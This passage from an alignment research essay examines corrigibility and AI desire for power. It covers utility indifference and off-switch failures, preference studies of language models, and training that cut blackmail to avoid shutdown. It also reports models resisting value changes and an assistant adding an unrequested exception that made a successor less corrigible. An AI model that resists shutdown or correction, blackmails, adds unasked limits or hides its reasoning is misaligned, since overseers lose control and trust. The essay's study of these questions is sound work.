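If the argument is right, a terminal desire for power should be among the first flaws that a corrigible agent reports. A desire to hold on to power interferes with anyone's ability to correct the agent, whereas a fondness for green paint needn't. The first time its overseers ask for some computers back, the agent will find that it wants to keep them. It also doesn't need to calculate a removal gain, because it only has to consider what its overseers would want. They would probably want to know about the desire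 even if it had done no harm so far.

However, the desire gives the agent a reason not to report it. Suppose the agent values keeping its overseers informed at 10, and reporting the desire would lose it power that it values at 4. It would then report the desire. But if the power at stake doubles in each period, it is worth 8 after one period and 16 after two, at which point the agent doesn't report the desire. So for the agent to report it, the agent has to notice the desire early or care more about informing its overseers as the stakes rise.

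Christiano's argument also fails for an agent that accepts correction only as a means. Such an agent might share its overseers' long-term values and let them correct it because correction usually serves those values. If its values turned out to differ slightly from theirs, it would have a reason to resist correction just when they needed to correct it. Christiano's preferred agent acts on its overseers' short-term preferences instead. It turns off when they press the off button because they want it to, whatever it expects to happen in the long run.

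Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what would happen if such an agent became much more intelligent. Yudkowsky worries that an AI that seemed corrigible when it was less capable than people might later reconsider the principle behind its behavior and start to act in extreme or unforeseen ways. Christiano replied that the agent would have no explicit principle of corrigibility to reconsider, because corrigibility would be part of how it reasons. That would protect corrigibility from reflection quite well, but only if the agent never asked why it reasons as it does, and the language-model agents that Seth Herd imagines would ask that question.

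Christiano described the argument as informal. He also accepted that an agent that learns corrigible reasoning from examples may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility doesn't protect against this.

### An agent that doesn't care about its off switch

Two years earlier, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in a paper also called *Corrigibility*, had listed four things that a corrigible agent must do at a minimum:

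- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

They then looked for a utility function that would produce this behavior in a simple case, where the only form of correction is a button that shuts the agent down. The agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent takes a final action. The utility function $U_N$ represents the agent's ordinary goals, and $U_S$ rewards shutting down properly.

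An obvious design is to have the agent follow $U_N$ unless someone presses the button, and $U_S$ if someone does. Suppose its ordinary work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 10, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 55. If it gives up 5 to prevent anyone from pressing it, it gets 95. Raising the value of shutdown to 200 causes the opposite problem, because the agent now does best if someone presses the button and might misbehave to make that happen.

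The proposed remedy is to make the agent indifferent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea with an AI system that people have wired to explosives in case it turns on humanity. A very intelligent system would simply take control of the explosives or of the person with the detonator, unless it somehow didn't care whether they went off. Soares and colleagues used a variation on this idea, which adds an adjustment $f$ to the value of being shut down:

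$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\[2pt] U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses it}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a_1]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a_1]$$

The first term of $f$ compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. In the example, $f$ is $100-10=90$, so the agent gets 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. It would no longer give up 5, or any amount, to change the chance of a press.

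Unfortunately, the agent also wouldn't put any effort into making sure the button works. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that connecting the machinery to the shutdown button takes 1 unit of effort, and that leaving the machinery running after a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −1,000 according to $U_S$.

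| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ordinary work, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Value of shutdown, if someone presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Adjustment | 89 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the machinery unconnected because the adjustment fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will do this no matter how little effort it saves or how bad the result of a failed shutdown would be. The same applies when the agent builds a successor or rewrites its own program.

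Suppose training has also given this agent a terminal desire for power, worth another 50 if it keeps running. The adjustment also rises by 50, so the agent still has no reason to resist the button, but it has no reason to tell anyone about the desire either. Until someone presses the button, it acts like an agent that has the same ordinary goals and believes that nobody will ever press it. If it reviewed its own program, it would drop its acceptance of shutdown as soon as this saved any effort, but it would count its desire for power as a reason to keep that desire. Reflection would therefore make the agent less corrigible without weakening its desire for power.

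The indifferent agent would even take reckless gambles, because it judges each action only by what happens if nobody presses the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its best move is to build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If nobody presses the button, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent expects 10 instead of 5. A power-seeking agent could reason the same way about a bid for power that has a 10% chance of success and is worth 1,000 if it succeeds. An ordinary agent would prefer a safe 200. The indifferent agent would arrange to be shut down if the bid failed, and would then make the bid because it valued it at the full 1,000. Armstrong's own version doesn't have the problem with the machinery, but it still leads agents to take bad gambles.

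Christiano's argument therefore needs an agent that positively wants its overseers to be able to correct it. An indifferent agent lets them fix an error they have found, but it won't help them look for others, and its successors may not let them fix anything. An agent that placed a value of even 2 on working controls would have connected the machinery. But Soares and colleagues didn't know how much effort such an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behavior. They warned that an agent told to preserve it no matter what might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

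### Making correction the main goal

One answer is to give the agent no other goal that could compete with accepting correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower particular people to guide, correct and control them. Harms argues that if developers balance this objective, called corrigibility, against other goals, the usefulness of power for those goals may eventually outweigh it.

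An accidental desire for power would be easy to notice in an agent that otherwise wants only to keep its principals in control, because the agent serves that goal less well as soon as it holds on to anything they want back. If the desire for power makes any difference at that point, the removal gain is positive. The desire caused no such early conflict for the agent with drives for physics, code and impressing its evaluators.

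Until then, though, the desire might go unnoticed. An agent that works to empower its principals will often gather money, computers and information for them, and training that rewards this could make the agent value the gathering for its own sake. As in the three-state example, the conflict appears only when the agent has to give up what it has gathered. To find out early, principals could often ask for things back, including things they don't need.

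Harms has become less confident about parts of the plan, though he still favours the general aim. He had proposed a mathematical definition of the principals' power for the agent to maximize, but later found that it would give the agent a reason to stop being corrigible and wreck the world. The definition compared how well people do in two situations and rewarded the agent for the difference. The agent could increase that difference by making the situation people would actually be in worse.

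Harms now also thinks that the image of a basin leaves out a difficulty. Two agents may be almost equally corrigible but work very differently inside, so the last step to full corrigibility might require an almost entirely new system. In the earlier arithmetic, overseers fixed half of the remaining errors each time, but small corrections might never remove the final 4% if those errors came from the way the system was built. He also expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear well before the trouble itself, because developers will train away whatever they can see.

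In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five goals in strict order of priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a limited reward for the task. No amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of deference, so the agent at the construction site would give up the whole 100 if deference required it. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a formal model where a person decides whether to switch it off. The proof is for an agent with exactly these goals in this order. If training added a desire for power, the first four goals would overrule it only if it ranked below them, and developers can't assume it would.

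*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes another approach, which scores each action by how well it would have served the agent's original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. The agent then loses nothing by accepting an update. The resulting goals also discourage the agent from deliberately changing itself. An agent with such a goal might therefore keep a desire for power when it reflected on its own, but let its overseers remove that desire.

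Researchers have done little testing of these ideas on trained models. Wilbin, introducing an October 2025 interview with Harms, reported that essentially no empirical work had followed Harms's proposal. The tests in *Corrigibility Transformation* used simple grid worlds, and language models that received the new goal in a prompt. The agents behaved corrigibly in those settings, but following an instruction to accept updates is different from learning to want oversight through training.

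### What language models report preferring

Researchers know more about language models' preferences after ordinary training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders.

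From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ to allow for inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

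More capable models gave answers that fitted this pattern better. They were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring one outcome to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled.

Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, then calculated how closely these scores matched each model's utilities. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Most models moderately favored outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this didn't change with capability. More capable models tended to strongly oppose power that relied on physical force, although a few capable ones still favored it.

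Mazeika and colleagues studied models' attitudes to value change by having them rate outcomes in which their own preferences had reversed. For example, a model that preferred a parrot to another gift would rate a future in which it preferred the other gift. The tendency to be more averse to reversing strong preferences than weak ones grew with capability. The researchers noted that the models were only rating descriptions of changes to their values, not resisting any change.

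More capable models were more protective of their strong preferences in general, but they liked non-coercive power about as much as less capable models did. These two trends don't support the idea that power is special. If attachment to power had also risen with capability, one might suspect that it was connected to the models' attachment to their values. However, these are differences between models, and the experiment didn't ask any model to reflect on its preferences.

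The study also found some preferences that look like accidental values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody intended. If asked outright, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's, even though its particular choices show that preference. The denial may be a trained answer rather than the result of reflection, but the example is still a reason not to rely on what a model says about its values.

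Critics of the method have objected that some models' answers depend heavily on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues replied that this is how some models express indifference. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order, so the analysis correctly treats it as having no preference. Critics have also objected that the answers may reflect only what a model says in its default role, with no context beyond the question. It might choose differently in the middle of a long task or while playing another character.

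A more serious doubt is whether these preferences motivate models at all. Other researchers elicited preferences from seven models in much the same way, then gave them four kinds of writing task, including persuasive essays and translations. They told each model that good work would bring about an outcome it had ranked either high or low. None of the models wrote reliably better for the outcomes it preferred, even when these included saving 1,000 lives. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, so they hadn't already been doing their best.

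The preferences may still affect what models choose. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. But a terminal desire for power is worrying because an agent with that desire would work for power and give up other things to get it. A model that picks the option that gives it more power on a questionnaire, but makes no effort to bring it about, doesn't have such a desire.

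### Which training carries over

Tests that let models act are more relevant. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, found that models from several developers sometimes acted in seriously unethical ways in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

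| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with this reasoning | about 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of advising people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most informative, because the training was least like the tests. The model was trained on conversations in which a person asked for advice, but in the tests it faced the temptation itself and could act on it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best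 on a broader automated audit, while training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores without making the model behave better in general.

Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

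These results lend some support to Christiano's argument, since they suggest that a disposition can spread beyond the situations in which a model learned it. They also suggest that models should learn the reasons for accepting correction. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model about to be shut down considers blackmail and rejects it, partly because, in its view, the company's new leaders are entitled to different priorities. A model that had only learned to give in would have fewer reasons to keep doing so if it ever questioned whether it should. But a model that accepts correction for a reason might stop accepting it if it came to think the reason was bad.

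Some of the findings also leave it unclear whether these values belong to the model itself or to Claude as a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5. If such a model examined its values at length, the outcome could depend on whether it took itself to be Claude.

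The tests don't isolate a desire for power. In the paper's example, the untrained model wants to stay in operation because its instructions tell it to serve American interests, which it can't do once the company shuts it down. If its stated reason is its real one, it wants to survive only so that it can serve those interests. Kutasov and colleagues also note that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning bad habits in training that rewards them, and a desire for power would most likely come from that kind of training.

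Other developers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on models that read documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs partway through training. The documents about bad behavior made a model behave worse in situations like those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference which documents a model had read. These results don't directly contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic used different models and documents and combined the documents with other training. But OpenAI's results make it risky to assume that a disposition will last through later training.

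In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, which was the best of many attempts. Lindsey also reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models come to reflect on their values without writing out their reasoning, overseers won't be able to read what they conclude. Overseers will have to examine a model's internal activity or rely on the model to tell them its conclusions, which Christiano's argument assumes it will do.

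### Which values models protect

Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, have acted to keep their trained values from being changed. They were mainly protecting a reluctance to help with harmful requests and a concern for animal welfare, not a desire for power. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), still called Claude 3 Opus probably his favorite current model and thought most current models were pretty well aligned. So a model can defend its values because they are good ones, and overseers can't treat such resistance as a sign that it wants power.

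An anecdote from December 2026 concerns the step in Christiano's argument where corrigible agents help make their successors more corrigible. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to be strongly corrigible, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that allowed a model to decline to carry out a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. The trained model then never consented to objectionable retraining, no matter how many of the documents it was trained on, although the same method had taught it other unlikely beliefs about itself.

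The exception may explain this failure, so the experiment doesn't test whether such training works. It is also only one person's experience. But the assisting model made the next one less corrigible than the overseer wanted, which is the opposite of what should happen inside Christiano's basin, and the change made room for a model's conscience. If that is typical, moral values are the ones most likely to make present models resist correction, because developers have worked hardest to instill them.

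### How to test for a desire for power itself

Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Kutasov and colleagues tried to distinguish wanting power for its own sake from wanting it as a means. The power scores are the same whether a model favors an outcome in which an AI controls a large budget because it likes control or because it imagines the budget paying for medical research.

Another experiment in *Utility Engineering* shows how researchers might begin to tell whether a model wants something as a means or for its own sake. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. For example, one starting point might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. More capable models gave the starting points ratings closer to what these chances justified, which suggests that they valued them as means. Researchers could test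 the desire for power in the same way. If a model rated control of a budget no higher than the chances of a good ending justified, it would probably want the control only as a means. If it still preferred to have the budget when nobody could ever spend it, that would be some evidence that it wanted control for its own sake.

A model's stated preferences may not motivate it, so a better test would give it something to do. The maze agent that collected more keys than it could use is a simple precedent. Researchers could give a language-model agent a job that needs ten computers, let it request as many as it likes even though extra ones would set back the job, and see whether it stops at ten. If it didn't, they could show it how much the extra computers had set back its work, ask it to consider whether it wanted to keep collecting them, and then give it another job. They would also need to test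 an agent with a different accidental habit, such as decorating its reports, to find out whether the desire for computers was harder to lose.
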